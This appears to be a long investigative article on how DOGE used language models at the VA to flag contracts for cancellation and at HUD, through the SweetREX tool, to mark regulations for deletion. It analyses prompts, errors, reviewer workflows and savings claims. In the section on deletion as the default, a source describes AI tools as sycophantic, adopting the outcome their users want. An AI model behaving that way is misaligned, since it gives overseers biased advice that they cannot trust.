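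Correcting only missed cancellations would push a tool like this toward canceling too much. Someone who looks for more cuts among the contracts that the model spared will find only that kind of error. Each new instruction then flags more contracts, including some that the reviewer never had in mind. To find contracts flagged by mistake, someone has to review the flagged ones too, preferably with people who know what they are for. The usual way to check for both kinds of error is to have specialists label a sample of contracts, run the script on the same sample and count the disagreements in each direction. Neither Lavingia nor ProPublica describes such a test. Without one, "not aggressive enough" was an impression, and nobody could know how many useful contracts the VA would lose for each wasteful one that a new instruction caught.

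### How an internet contract became munchable

The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. ProPublica published the model's explanation for one of them, and the prompt makes it fairly easy to see how the model could have reached that result.

In the first pass, the model had to describe the contract, including who benefited from it. It would have found a company providing data services for internet connectivity. Employees are the direct users of an office connection, so an accurate description would probably not have mentioned patients. The system prompt also already included an instruction to look for services that employees could handle themselves.

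In the second pass, the model had to label the document "N/A" if it was a modification. It gave a verdict instead, so it presumably classified the document as an original contract. If the document was an IDIQ contract, the instructions favored termination, since internet service is not a medical device or, in any obvious sense, "core medical/benefits" work.

An internet connection did not qualify for Level 0 because it is not a physical examination or a medical procedure. It did not qualify for Level 1 because an internet provider is not a consultant. That left Level 2. Employees use the connection for work that supports other employees, who may in turn support doctors and nurses, and the model classified the service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care."

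The model also wrote that the VA "could likely" do the work itself. Among the prompt's examples of easily insourced work, the closest to an internet contract is basic computer support, which is a poor match. VA employees can set up a router or help a colleague log in, but the VA would still have to buy the connection from a telecommunications company. The prompt did not require the model to consider how canceling the contract would affect an office.

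None of the 17 exceptions covers communications. The only instruction that might have exempted the contract is in the system prompt, where Lavingia told the model to spare "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care." The model called the service IT infrastructure but had already placed it several layers from patients, so it did not qualify as "directly" supporting their care.

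This mistake differs from a wrong dollar amount because every step follows from the instructions. A newer model that could read the whole contract would probably have got the amount right, but it could still have called internet service munchable if it applied the criteria literally. Or it might have guessed that Lavingia did not want to disconnect the VA's offices, since most people know that an office needs the internet. For a less familiar service, such as maintaining obscure hospital equipment, common sense would not have helped either the model or Lavingia.

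### Publishing the code

In late March, Lavingia published a version of the script on the code-sharing website GitHub. He had asked Musk for permission at a DOGE staff meeting, after Musk invited ideas for improving DOGE's public image. Lavingia told ProPublica that he wanted others to use and improve the script, and that it "would have been cool" if the whole federal government had adopted it. According to a Hacker News commenter whose discussion was copied on the website frontpage, his description of the code included the line "All code leads to human review."

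Some VA contractors noticed and wrote to him to ask how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. A company could not rewrite a contract it had already signed, but it could learn from the code which arguments were likely to work, such as stressing a link to direct patient care. This was more than contractors had learned from the VA in February, but a company could not tell from the criteria alone whether the model had flagged its contract.

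Lavingia thinks he lost his job over an interview. In May he told the magazine Fast Company that the government was less inefficient than he had expected and that he had hoped for "more easy wins." DOGE asked whether he had cleared the interview, and he said he had not. According to The Public's Radio's *Former DOGE engineer on his experience working for the cost cutting unit*, his access ended on May 9, and he said nobody told him why. The VA defended the use of AI to review contracts as "a commonsense precedent," but declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using his script.

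## What reporters found in the contract list, June 2025

Lavingia's dismissal helped the reporters investigating his script. Brandon Roberts of ProPublica had spoken to him while he still worked for DOGE, but only off the record. After Lavingia lost his access in May, GIJN reported, he agreed to speak publicly and explained the code down to individual lines. The VA declined to comment on his dismissal. ProPublica published two articles on June 6, 2025, one about the tool and its results and one about the prompts. Almost everything the public knows about how the script treated real contracts comes from these articles.

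### How the reporters checked the list

Roberts and his colleague Vernal Coleman had the prompts, the contracts that the model had flagged and the reasons it generated, so they could trace a flag back to an instruction in the prompts and then read the contract to see what it was for. ProPublica also shared the code and the flagged contracts with half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. All said the code was flawed, and many objected to any use of AI to guide cuts at the VA.

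The VA had refused to give the reporters or Congress details of its cancellations, so the reporters looked up the flagged contracts on public contracting websites and checked whether and when the VA had canceled them. They also tried to reach people who knew what the contractors did.

The model had flagged more than 2,000 contracts in the results the reporters obtained. Those results may not be final. Coleman told GIJN that the leak contained "at least some results of the first attempts" to run the code, and Lavingia changed the prompt after seeing early output. Lavingia later said he had identified more than 4,000 potential cuts, according to Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, a July 2025 New York Times article. A later, more aggressive prompt could explain the difference, or he may have counted contracts he found another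 way.

Either number is a small part of the VA's 76,000 contracts. But ProPublica did not report how many contracts the model processed, so it is unclear what share of them it flagged.

### The $34 million contracts

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at exactly $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the model had overstated their value almost a thousandfold.

At $34 million each, the 1,100 contracts would be worth $37.4 billion. Fahrenthold and colleagues reported that the VA had $67 billion in contracts and that DOGE wanted it to cut 10 percent, or $6.7 billion. The wrong figure therefore put these contracts at more than half of the VA's contract spending and over five times the savings target. The true total can't be calculated from the published findings because $35,000 was the low end. If all 1,100 had been that small, they would have been worth $38.5 million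 together, close to the $34 million the model assigned to each one.

ProPublica's explanation suggests that the wrong amounts came from the documents given to the model, although ProPublica called them hallucinations, the usual term for model output that has no basis in the material provided. In some cases the program gave the model an outdated version of a contract, which showed a misleadingly large amount. In others the model copied an irrelevant number from the page. Agencies often change a contract's value after signing it, and they record each change in a separate document. Lavingia's program never combined these documents, so the model could copy a number correctly and still get the contract's current value wrong.

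This does not quite explain why the same figure came up 1,100 times, since scattered misreadings should produce different numbers. A likelier source is a number that appeared in many of the documents, such as the spending limit of a large parent contract under which the VA had placed hundreds of small orders. That is a guess, since the reporters did not say where the $34 million came from.

The program already prompted the model for each contract's number, which Lavingia could have used to look up the contract's value in USAspending. Waldo Jaquith, a former Treasury contracting official, told ProPublica that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct."

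There is no public record of the corrections that Lavingia said VA staff made, and the staff also got contract values wrong. Bureaucracy Times reported that in May 2025 the department told Congress one contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the real figure was about $74 million.

The wrong amounts probably had little effect on which contracts the model flagged, because it evaluated the contracts in a separate step and the criteria mostly ignored price. They could have done more damage afterwards. An official with 2,000 flagged contracts and a few days to review them would sensibly start with the most expensive. If most of the 1,100 were on the flagged list, which is unclear from the articles, a $35,000 order would have ranked alongside a real $34 million contract. Savings estimates based on the list would have been even less accurate.

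### Useful contracts on the list

One flagged contract paid for preventive maintenance on ceiling lifts at VA medical centers, including three sites in Maryland. These lifts are motorized hoists that run along an overhead track, and hospital staff use them to move patients who cannot move themselves. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" and required proper maintenance and inspection.

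The model's input evidently didn't include that description. This was the contract for which it returned "Not found" throughout, even for the vendor and the contract number, which normally appear on the first page. It had probably received almost no readable text, perhaps because the file was a poor scan. It still labeled the contract munchable, on the grounds that there was no "evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and on the assumption that the contract was for administrative or similar services.

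The prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, so the model might well have spared the ceiling-lift contract if it had read the text. Instead, the model had no details to apply the criteria to and treated that lack of evidence as a reason to cancel, whereas on the internet contract the criteria themselves led to a bad answer. A person with an unreadable file would presumably have asked for another copy. Lavingia could have had the program do something similar by setting aside any contract for which the model found no details. ProPublica did not report how many other flagged contracts had this problem.

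The model's clearest mistakes were flagging audit and compliance contracts despite Lavingia's exceptions for them. These were errors under any definition of waste, because the model's instructions excluded those contracts.

How to judge other cases depends on what one thinks of the instructions. The model labeled a core piece of the VA's contract procurement system "munchable." ProPublica blamed missing context, as Lavingia had not told the model how the VA operates. The label follows easily enough from the prompt, because purchasing software is far removed from bedside nursing. But hospitals need to buy drugs and equipment, and even an agency that wants to cancel contracts needs a system to track them.

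The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work for VA employees, and it was not obviously wrong about any particular one. (The same article says that the model gave this reason in a third of cases, which would be closer to 700. The reporters may have counted each contract once, even if the program had read several documents for it.) VA staff may well have been able to run a training course or produce a video, but the model could not determine whether anyone had time. On top of the hiring freeze, the administration wanted to cut around 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 employees. When ProPublica published its findings, the VA had not explained how fewer people would take over the contractors' work. In July the department dropped the 80,000 target but said it still expected about 30,000 employees to leave, according to Fahrenthold and colleagues.

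Like Lavingia, the VA wanted to bring work in-house, and it had given that reason for many of its March cancellations. The model was therefore applying something close to official policy, but with much less information than a VA manager would have. The VA also wanted to cut duplicate contracts, but the model could hardly have found them because it was never given two contracts together.

### What the experts objected to

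Jaquith made the broadest objection. He told ProPublica that AI was "absolutely the wrong tool for this" because it "gives convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong," and that the VA needed people whose job was to do the work. The published reasons support his first point. For instance, the explanation for the ceiling-lift contract reads as if someone had looked for signs of medical care and found none.

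Cary Coglianese, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that general-purpose models were reliable enough for "something as complex and involved as this." He also objected to Lavingia's prompt, which he said seemed to be written on the assumption that contracts are "almost inherently wasteful."

Shobita Parthasarathy's objection was narrower, and Lavingia could have met it with a few words in the prompt saying whether to spare psychosocial support. The doubts about reliability applied to models that were already old in early 2025, and a stronger model given whole contracts would resolve some of them. Coglianese's second objection would remain, because a better model that followed the prompt literally would have been more consistent in flagging services that the VA was right to buy.

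Lavingia offered little defense. "I'm sure mistakes were made," he told ProPublica. "Mistakes are always made." He compared following his program's output to an episode of the television comedy *The Office* in which a character drives into a lake because his navigation device tells him to. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because the driver could see the lake, while an official who read that a contract was probably for administrative services would have had to open it to learn that it covered ceiling lifts.

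### No error rate for the list

Nobody knows what share of the 2,000 labels were wrong. The reporters looked for mistakes, as they should have, and published telling ones, but those examples don't show whether the VA could do without most of the contracts on the list. The 1,100 bad values are wrong amounts, and an entry with the wrong amount can still have the right label.

By checking a random sample of 200 flagged contracts, the VA could have estimated the share flagged by mistake to within about seven percentage points. It would have needed some outside reviewers, because the people who know a contract best often have a stake in keeping it. The check would have taken a few weeks, and people outside the department could not easily have done it without the VA's cooperation.

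### Which flagged contracts the VA canceled

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had canceled by early June. One paid for maintenance of a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments. Another, with Columbia University, was for blood sample analysis for a VA research project. A third provided tools to measure and improve the care that nurses give, and a fourth was for social media tools to recruit nurses, according to a ProPublica follow-up published the next week. The recruitment contract is a good match for the prompt, which listed recruitment services as munchable.

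Lavingia and the VA both said that employees had reviewed everything on the list before the department decided what to cancel. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, told ProPublica that the reviews were "careful and methodical," much as the department had described them in March. He said the VA would not cancel work it could not do itself unless it had a contingency plan.

If that is true, someone at the VA looked at the gene sequencing contract and decided the department could manage without it. There may have been a good reason, such as an old machine that was due for replacement, but the VA never gave one. Many employees told ProPublica they could not see who had made the final decision on a particular contract. Two senators wrote to the VA's inspector general asking for an investigation and said the department had produced no evidence of contingency planning before the cancellations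 (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025).

AI did not necessarily cause the cancellation of these two dozen contracts. The VA had announced 585 other cancellations before Lavingia arrived, so his tool could not have chosen those. Some later coverage still linked AI to hundreds of cancellations. GIJN's headline describes the tool as "munching" hundreds of contracts, and its article moves directly from about 600 cancellations to the "prominent role" of AI in choosing them.

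Even for the two dozen, a match is weak evidence that the script caused the cancellation. Fahrenthold and colleagues reported that DOGE staff had built their original list of more than 870 contracts by focusing on those categorized as "consulting" or "research," and that the VA eventually canceled more than 350 of them. The gene sequencing and blood analysis contracts both supported research, so DOGE staff could have found them in that earlier search without a language model. The VA was also canceling research-related contracts more broadly; KFF Health News reported at least 37 such cancellations, including some for genomic sequencing.

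ProPublica wrote in another follow-up that the script had tagged the contracts and the VA had "later killed" them. The order of events proves little, because winding down a contract can take months, as Kasperowicz told Military.com (*VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts*, 2025). ProPublica's reporters did not say in these articles whether they had compared the two dozen contracts with the February list.

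Some overlap would also have occurred by chance. The 2,000 flagged contracts made up about 2.6 percent of the VA's 76,000. Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655 canceled contracts, according to ProPublica. If the VA had chosen those 655 without looking at Lavingia's list, about 17 of them would have been on it anyway, and probably more, because DOGE's earlier search and the script both targeted consulting and support work. So two dozen matches are not many more than one would expect if the VA had ignored the list. However, two dozen is a minimum, and the reporters did not say how many of the flagged contracts they looked up. A full comparison might have found hundreds of matches, which would be much harder to explain by chance.

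Public records can also mislead about why a contract ended. The VA reported that it had canceled three contracts with Barrier Free Lifts, a Florida company that maintained devices for moving patients from wheelchairs to beds, and DOGE claimed more than $250,000 in savings. Fahrenthold and colleagues found that the company appeared to be defunct. Its landlord said the employees had vanished around February and left behind a warehouse full of medical supplies. Nothing connects these contracts to the ceiling-lift contract that the model flagged, but if one of them had been on Lavingia's list, it would have looked as if AI had led to the cancellation of a patient-safety contract.

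Public debate tended to conflate the harm from a cancellation with AI's role in it. At a forum in June, lawmakers criticized the script and heard from Benjamin Ambrose, whose job under a canceled contract was to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said nobody was left at the VA to do that work. If he was right, the cancellation did real damage, but nobody at the forum is reported to have shown that his contract was on the munchable list.

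Lavingia says the list had little influence. He told the Times that DOGE had already lost its credibility at the VA by the time he arrived, and that nobody seemed to listen when he proposed more cuts. "By the time that I got there, the power had shifted back," he said. In an NPR interview carried by The Public's Radio, he said that the agencies made the decisions and DOGE got the bad press. He has an obvious interest in playing down what his program did. Still, his account fits the small number of known matches better than the idea that VA officials were working through his list. It also fits what other people told the Times, which was that the VA's leaders had a very bad experience in February and were now treating DOGE's targets more as suggestions than as orders.

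The list may have had more influence after June. The VA had not ruled out using the script again, and Kasperowicz told ProPublica that the VA was reviewing all 76,000 contracts. In July he told the Times that the department had identified 31,000 contracts it could end or scale back, far more than Lavingia ever claimed to have found. He did not provide a list, so nobody outside the government could check whether the script had flagged any of them.

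## How the tool for deleting regulations worked

In April 2025, while Lavingia was still at the VA, DOGE staff at HUD began using AI on regulations. Scott Langmack, a DOGE senior adviser, emailed HUD employees to introduce Christopher Sweet. Sweet had joined as a special assistant, though Langmack thought "AI computer programming quant analyst" would be a better title. Sweet was a third-year economics and data science student on leave from the University of Chicago. He had no government experience, according to The Independent's *A DOGE staffer who hasn’t even graduated college yet is using AI*, which drew on WIRED's reporting.

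### From a housing spreadsheet to SweetREX

Sweet started with the Office of Public and Indian Housing, which runs HUD's public housing and Native American programs. He used AI to compare the office's rules with the laws behind them, and put together an Excel spreadsheet of areas where HUD might have "overreached", with suggested changes. Employees had to review the suggestions and justify any rejections. One HUD source told WIRED that having AI recommend revisions to regulations sounded "crazy", but appreciated how much the team relied on people to confirm the changes.

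Sweet's work was a trial for a larger effort. Several sources told WIRED that he was leading an administration-wide project to cut regulations with AI, according to the Chicago Maroon, his university's student newspaper. In February, before his appointment, the General Services Administration had written a guide that called on agencies to use automation to remove or revise "outdated" rules. It also told them to use AI to review new administration documents and sort them by content and by the administration's priorities. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes the guide, which the legal nonprofit obtained through a public records request.

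Democracy Forward also obtained the HUD records that best explain Sweet's tool. They include instructions for reviewers that Langmack forwarded in late May and early June, in an email thread called "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets." The instructions attribute the analysis to "the system" without mentioning AI, so Democracy Forward inferred that a model produced the spreadsheets. That is probably right, because HUD released the same instructions together with slides about its AI tool.

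The tool went by several names. A July 1 DOGE presentation on a plan to eliminate about 100,000 rules called it the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool", according to a Washington Post excerpt in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. In August WIRED reported the name "SweetREX Deregulation AI Plan Builder", as Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) notes. The released guides and slides, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, combine the two names, which almost certainly refer to the same software. The "Sweet" in "SweetREX" comes from Sweet's name, and "REX" may come from "regulation extermination", a phrase on one of the cover slides.

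### What the model received

SweetREX evaluated regulations one section at a time. For each section, the program gave the model the statutes cited as authority for that section and for the part, or group of related sections, that contained it. It took the citations from the online Code of Federal Regulations and the statutes' text from the House of Representatives' website for federal statutes. According to the slides' feature list, the program then identified the most relevant statutory paragraphs, summarized the section, gave reasons for its recommendation and showed how the section would read after the deletions.

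SweetREX was better designed than Lavingia's tool. Lavingia had sent his model the opening pages of a contract and nothing to compare them with, whereas SweetREX supplied the law that a regulation was supposed to carry out. A reviewer could also look up the paragraph the model relied on and check whether the model had interpreted it correctly.

The sample regulation on the slide about inputs, however, suggests that the program could miss some of the legal authority for a regulation. The sample comes from HUD's ethics rules, which forbid most employees to own certain housing debt or have a financial interest in projects that HUD subsidizes. The rules cite several statutes as authority, along with two executive orders and parts of the government-wide ethics regulations. If the program fetched only statutes, as the slide indicates, the model would not have seen the orders or the ethics regulations,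 and it could have concluded that no law required the ban.

Executive Order 14219, which DOGE was trying to carry out, arguably doesn't cover these same rules. Its text in the Federal Register exempts "any matter pertaining to the executive branch's management of its employees". DOGE staff may have chosen the page only to show where a regulation lists its authority. But their workflow has no step for checking exemptions, so a reviewer would have had to notice the problem and take the section out of the process.

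The slide does not list court decisions, agencies' reasons for adopting rules, or data on what the rules cost. These omissions matter more for some of the tool's criteria than for others.

### Required by statute, yes or no

The model's main finding was a yes or no on whether a section was "statutorily required", meaning that an act of Congress mandated it. If the answer was no, the tool recommended deleting the section. If it was yes, the tool could still recommend deleting individual clauses.

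Trump's order had targeted rules that were unlawful or did more harm than good, not every rule that Congress had left optional. The July presentation partly reflected this distinction. As the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the presentation, DOGE wanted to delete regulations that were neither required by statute nor needed for a department to operate effectively. The model could assess only whether a statute required a rule, so employees had to object to the deletion of rules they needed.

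A short guide for reviewers includes part of the model's reasoning. The model seems to have recommended deleting section 993.48, apparently part of the Agriculture Department's rules on marketing California prunes, because it found no provision "implicitly necessitating this general compliance statement." The word "implicitly" suggests that the prompt let the model count implied as well as explicit requirements, which would have protected some sections. But when the model failed to find a requirement, it concluded that there was none. It would presumably have reached the same conclusion if the relevant law had been missing from its input, since SweetREX, like Lavingia's script, had no label for cases with too little information.

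DOGE staff said they had written more than 8,000 words of prompts, but the prompts are not public. HUD withheld over 100 documents about the tool, treating AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" as privileged, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD redacted all of one slide except its heading, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance," which suggests that the prompts made it hard for a regulation to pass the tool's review. Without the text, nobody outside the government can tell how hard it was or what instructions the model had for uncertain cases.

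### The nine criteria

HUD did release the nine criteria, which appear both in Langmack's instructions and on a slide about the prompts. Seven come from the seven classes of regulation in Executive Order 14219, with some changes in wording. DOGE staff added the other two.

| Criterion in SweetREX | Kind of judgment | Compared with the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal | Nearly the same |
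| 2. Raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power | Legal | Nearly the same |
| 3. Rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power | Legal | Adds that the statute lacks a clear guiding principle |
| 4. Addresses major social, political or economic issues without clear authority | Legal | Narrower: the order covers matters of "significance" |
| 5. Imposes significant private costs that appear to outweigh public benefits | Policy | Adds "appear to" |
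| 6. Harms national interests by unjustifiably impeding areas like innovation | Policy | Drops "significantly" and most of the order's nine examples |
| 7. Places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises | Policy | Broader: "or" replaces "and" |
| 8. Merely restates the statute | Drafting | New |
| 9. Explicitly uses race-based classifications or treats people differently by race | Legal and policy | New |

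The change to the seventh criterion could have had a large effect. The order covers regulations that both burden small business and impede private enterprise. DOGE's version covers regulations that burden either small businesses or private enterprises, so a rule that burdened only the largest banks could qualify.

The first four criteria are questions of law. According to Langmack's instructions, the criteria also derive from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. Judges still have to work out how much discretion Congress gave the agency. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the ruling only "vaguely articulates" the ways Congress can grant discretion, and that a language model could not make reasoned judgments about it. The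 claim about language models is probably too sweeping, since a model can usually match a regulation to a statute that orders an agency to publish a form by a certain date. A model would have had much more trouble with a broad grant of authority that courts had been interpreting for decades, especially if it was given only the statute. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* is the fullest outside account of the records.

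Criteria 5 to 7 are policy judgments, and DOGE staff labeled each one as a "high-level policy" consideration or judgment. To decide whether the cost of a housing safety rule outweighs its benefits, for example, someone needs an estimate of what landlords spend on compliance and how many injuries the rule prevents. The statutes in the model's input would rarely contain either number. According to the slides, the documents would include "basic economic impact", with a more complex analysis to follow in "a month or so." Until then, the model could judge only from the wording of the section and what it had learned in training, and it could easily have written a persuasive paragraph for either conclusion.

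Deleting a section that repeats a statute leaves everyone with the same obligations, so the redundancy criterion seems harmless but saves businesses very little. It is also in some tension with the first criterion, because a section could fail either by going too far beyond the statute or by staying too close to it. Deleting repetition would still have raised the totals, because SweetREX measured its eliminations by word count. Cato illustrates why word count is a poor measure of burden with a federal banking regulation in which one section contained 1.5 percent of the words but accounted for 47 percent of the violations that examiners cited.

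The race criterion applies "regardless of intent." It is not in the order, and DOGE staff did not explain in the released documents why they added it. It could have caused trouble in the office where Sweet started, which runs housing programs for Native Americans. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has treated membership in a recognized tribe as a political status, not a racial one, but a model that was given no court decisions might have classified it as racial. The withheld prompts may have dealt with this.

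### Reviewing one section

Each section had its own row in a spreadsheet, and employees responded in yellow columns. The short guide uses section 1435.318 of the Agriculture Department's regulations as an example. Since this is not a HUD regulation, DOGE staff had presumably run the tool on another department's rules by then or were preparing to.

The section sets penalties under the federal sugar program, which limits how much sugar companies may sell. Under paragraph (a), a processor that knowingly exceeds its allocation must pay a fine of three times the market value of the excess sugar. Paragraph (b) lets the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that finances farm programs, collect damages from some processors that gave it incomplete or wrong information. Paragraph (c) sets a fine for sugarcane growers who knowingly harvest more than their farm's share.

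In the example, paragraphs (a) and (b) are in brackets, apparently to mark them for deletion, but paragraph (c) is not. The guide doesn't explain why. If the statute already sets the same fine, the model may have classified paragraph (a) as redundant. It may have kept paragraph (c) because that is the only paragraph that begins by citing a statute. If so, its output depended partly on how the agency had drafted the section.

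Reviewers looked for partial deletions only in sections that were being kept, so this example assumes that the model found the section statutorily required. A sugar specialist who agreed with everything would select "AGREE" and leave the proposed deletions unchanged, and paragraphs (a) and (b) would be deleted.

To save paragraph (a), the specialist would enter its number in a column called "Elimination Reversal." Under the instructions, the specialist would also explain in about three or four sentences why the text was essential for "core mission functions, statutory obligations, or program integrity." The specialist might write that, without a fine, processors would have little reason to keep to their allocations. To delete paragraph (c) as well, the specialist would enter its number in a different column and add roughly one sentence.

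The specialist could also delete the whole section, including the part the model had found to be required, by selecting "DISAGREE" and giving a one-sentence reason. No further analysis was needed. A reviewer in the policy office therefore had to write less to overrule a finding that Congress had required a rule than to save a single paragraph, although lawyers were supposed to look at the result.

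If the model had found that the section was not required, "AGREE" would have deleted it and ended the review. "DISAGREE" would have kept it, but the specialist would have had to write three or four sentences and then look for clauses to delete anyway. "DISAGREE" therefore kept a section after a "no" (not required) but deleted one after a "yes" (required). DOGE staff spelled this out in capital letters in the short guide, so they evidently saw that people might mix up the two effects.

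A reviewer could also select "EXCLUDE" if another rulemaking already covered the section, or if the agency had originally negotiated it with the affected groups and could not simply delete it. Reviewers could also request small wording changes to fix problems caused by a deletion. In one of Langmack's examples, deleting a section that defines a director's role requires changing "Director" to "Secretary" in another section. This shows that DOGE staff knew sections depended on each other. The software was supposed to consider effects across regulations, but experts at Cato warned that AI tools often struggled to keep track of overlapping rules in large volumes of text. A reviewer working row by row could miss the same connections.

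Reviewers could say that a section needed a substantial rewrite only "as a last resort", and the section then went into a separate process. This is a limitation because many outdated rules need a new number or form, and deleting them would leave a gap.

### Deletion as the default

Under Langmack's instructions, the proposed regulatory eliminations were "the default case," and employees had to record their reasons only if they disagreed. DOGE staff would then go over the suggested changes with those employees, "at times" with a lawyer, if one was available.

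A reviewer who wanted to keep 100 of 200 sections marked for deletion would have to write three or four sentences for each, or 300 to 400 in total, and then search those sections for clauses to cut. Agreeing to delete all 200 required no writing. Some reviewers would have done the extra work for the rules they cared about most and accepted deletion in doubtful cases, especially under a deadline.

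Some pressure of this kind was arguably reasonable. Agencies rarely volunteer their own rules for repeal, and according to one of the slides, many departments had missed the president's 60-day deadline for listing rules to cut. If DOGE had asked each office which regulations it could do without, it might have received very short lists. Under the default, someone had to explain why an old rule still mattered. HUD employees also had three or four sentences for this, more than the 255 characters the VA had allowed for defending a contract, and they had instructions on what a good justification should cover.

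The default made it easier to agree with the model than to disagree, whether or not the model was right. If the model wrongly labeled a section as not required by statute, a busy reviewer could turn that mistake into an official recommendation with one click. Rulemaking law, by contrast, requires an agency to justify repealing a rule.

A source familiar with the records also told FedScoop that AI tools are "sycophantic" and tend to adopt the outcome their users want, which would make the model itself more likely to recommend deletion. The slide about the prompts also suggests a bias toward deletion, since it describes the criteria as things "for the AI to go after." This evidence is only suggestive. Measuring the bias would require running the prompts on sections that lawyers had already judged independently, and HUD has not released the prompts.

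The use of an employee's explanation also depended on whether the employee had added something to delete. The short guide describes comments on partial deletions as a "note to self" unless the reviewer had done so, in which case even a one-sentence explanation could feed into the repeal documents and end up in the Federal Register. This makes sense for software that drafts repeals, which have to justify what the agency is removing. But an employee's defense of a clause, however careful, might go no further than the spreadsheet.

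### From spreadsheet to final rule

After the review, the legal team would upload the spreadsheet to the government's rulemaking website. The software would return a marked-up copy of the regulation, a proposed rule and a direct final rule, which is a shortcut for uncontroversial changes. DOGE staff provided both kinds of rule because the extra effort was "minimal." Reviewers could recommend which one the lawyers should use, and were instructed to choose the proposed rule if a deletion might be controversial.

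The drafts included the preamble, where an agency explains its reasons. When a reviewer had simply agreed with the model, those reasons would presumably have come from the model. Employees who agreed with a deletion but not with the rationale could explain how their reasoning differed. Lawyers were then supposed to edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.

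The spreadsheet also had columns where policy staff and lawyers could record whether they had finished their reviews and mark an unresolved conflict or a section that needed rewriting. According to the short guide, the AI application did not refer to these columns. Judging by that description, the software would have drafted a repeal even if the lawyers had not signed off or two reviewers disagreed, so someone had to check for these problems before uploading the spreadsheet.

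After the public commented on a proposal, the software would group the comments by argument and summarize each group. Lawyers could regroup them and then select the arguments they believed "should be in the Final Rule." Grouping is useful when thousands of people send the same form letter, but if one housing authority points out a problem that nobody else has noticed, its comment could be overlooked in a larger group. The agency has to answer significant comments, so the lawyers could not safely rely on the summaries alone.

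After the lawyers made their selection, the software would write the final rule and email it to them within minutes. Another version of the workflow gives this job to the program staff. It also adds a step in which the tool updates earlier "notifications", probably the notices HUD sends to explain its rules.

DOGE staff stressed throughout that employees remained in charge. They wrote on one slide that policy and legal teams "make all the decisions", and used similar language in the July presentation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) called this "a sage warning" but asked whether agencies would heed it. The foundation raised this doubt although it supports deregulation and thought AI was well suited to searching the federal code for duplication.

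### How much time the tool was supposed to save

The slides are partly a sales pitch. One chart compares "DOGE ai" with an unnamed "Other ai" on 13 features, including the ability to analyze long documents "without crashing," and credits DOGE's tool with all of them and the other tool with none.

The main claim was that SweetREX would cut working time by 93 percent and increase output 15 times, which fits a reduction from 36 hours to 2.4 hours. These totals almost certainly cover the whole process for one regulatory section, because the slide's heading is "Average Hours Required Per Regulatory Section" and its columns run from legal research to the final rule. Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* gives a matching figure of 3.6 million hours for 100,000 regulations, or 36 hours each. However, FedScoop reported the totals as the time needed to review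 more than 100,000 public comments, and The Conference Board's *Can DOGE Use AI for Deregulation?* also took the 93 percent to refer to comments.

Lawyers account for 30 of the 36 hours on the slide: 10 to draft the proposal, 10 to deal with comments and 10 to write the final rule. With AI, these would fall to 30, 12 and 30 minutes, or 1.2 hours in total. The remaining six hours, presumably for policy staff, would also fall to 1.2 hours.

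DOGE staff's figures for lawyers add up only if lawyers spend zero hours, with or without AI, on the first stage, which is researching what the statute requires and selecting what to keep. The main question the model had to answer was whether Congress required a rule. That is a legal question, even though policy employees may know a program better than its lawyers do. Lawyers could still catch a mistake while editing the draft, for which they would have half an hour per section.

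The baseline is doubtful as well. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even for rules that the department wanted to issue quickly. Taken literally, 10 hours for 100,000 comments would mean that a lawyer now reads and answers almost three comments a second. The figure makes more sense as an average, since one repeal can cover many sections and most attract few comments. The 12 minutes would then be an average too, so it does not show that people could deal with 100,000 comments that quickly. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), an article by the investigative outlet the Lever, says the tool could process 100,000 comments in less than half an hour. Software might sort them in that time, but people would need much longer to read enough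 of them to check the sorting.

Some of the savings were also forecasts. The slide lists August 1 next to comment analysis and September 1 next to the final rule. These look like release dates for software that was not ready when DOGE staff made the presentation. If so, the staff could not yet have timed anyone using it on a real repeal.

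## What became of the plan to cut half of federal regulations

In a presentation dated July 1, 2025, DOGE staff proposed using the tool they had tried at HUD to delete half of all federal regulations by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office. The Washington Post obtained the slides and reported on them later that month, in a story that JL (2025) reposted in *DOGE Builds AI Tool*. A White House spokesman told the Post that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit", and the White House told E&E News that it was exploring "all options" (*Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*).

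### 100,000 deletions in under seven months

DOGE staff estimated that there were about 200,000 federal regulations. By their estimate, Congress required 38 percent of them, agencies needed another 12 percent that no statute required, and the remaining 50 percent could be eliminated. By "regulation" they almost certainly meant a single section, which was the unit the tool evaluated.

The Post could not establish where these figures came from. The 12 percent is especially hard to explain because only agency employees could identify rules of that kind, and most agencies had not started using the tool by early July. DOGE staff may have extrapolated from HUD. They also promised savings of $3.3 trillion a year, about a tenth of the US economy.

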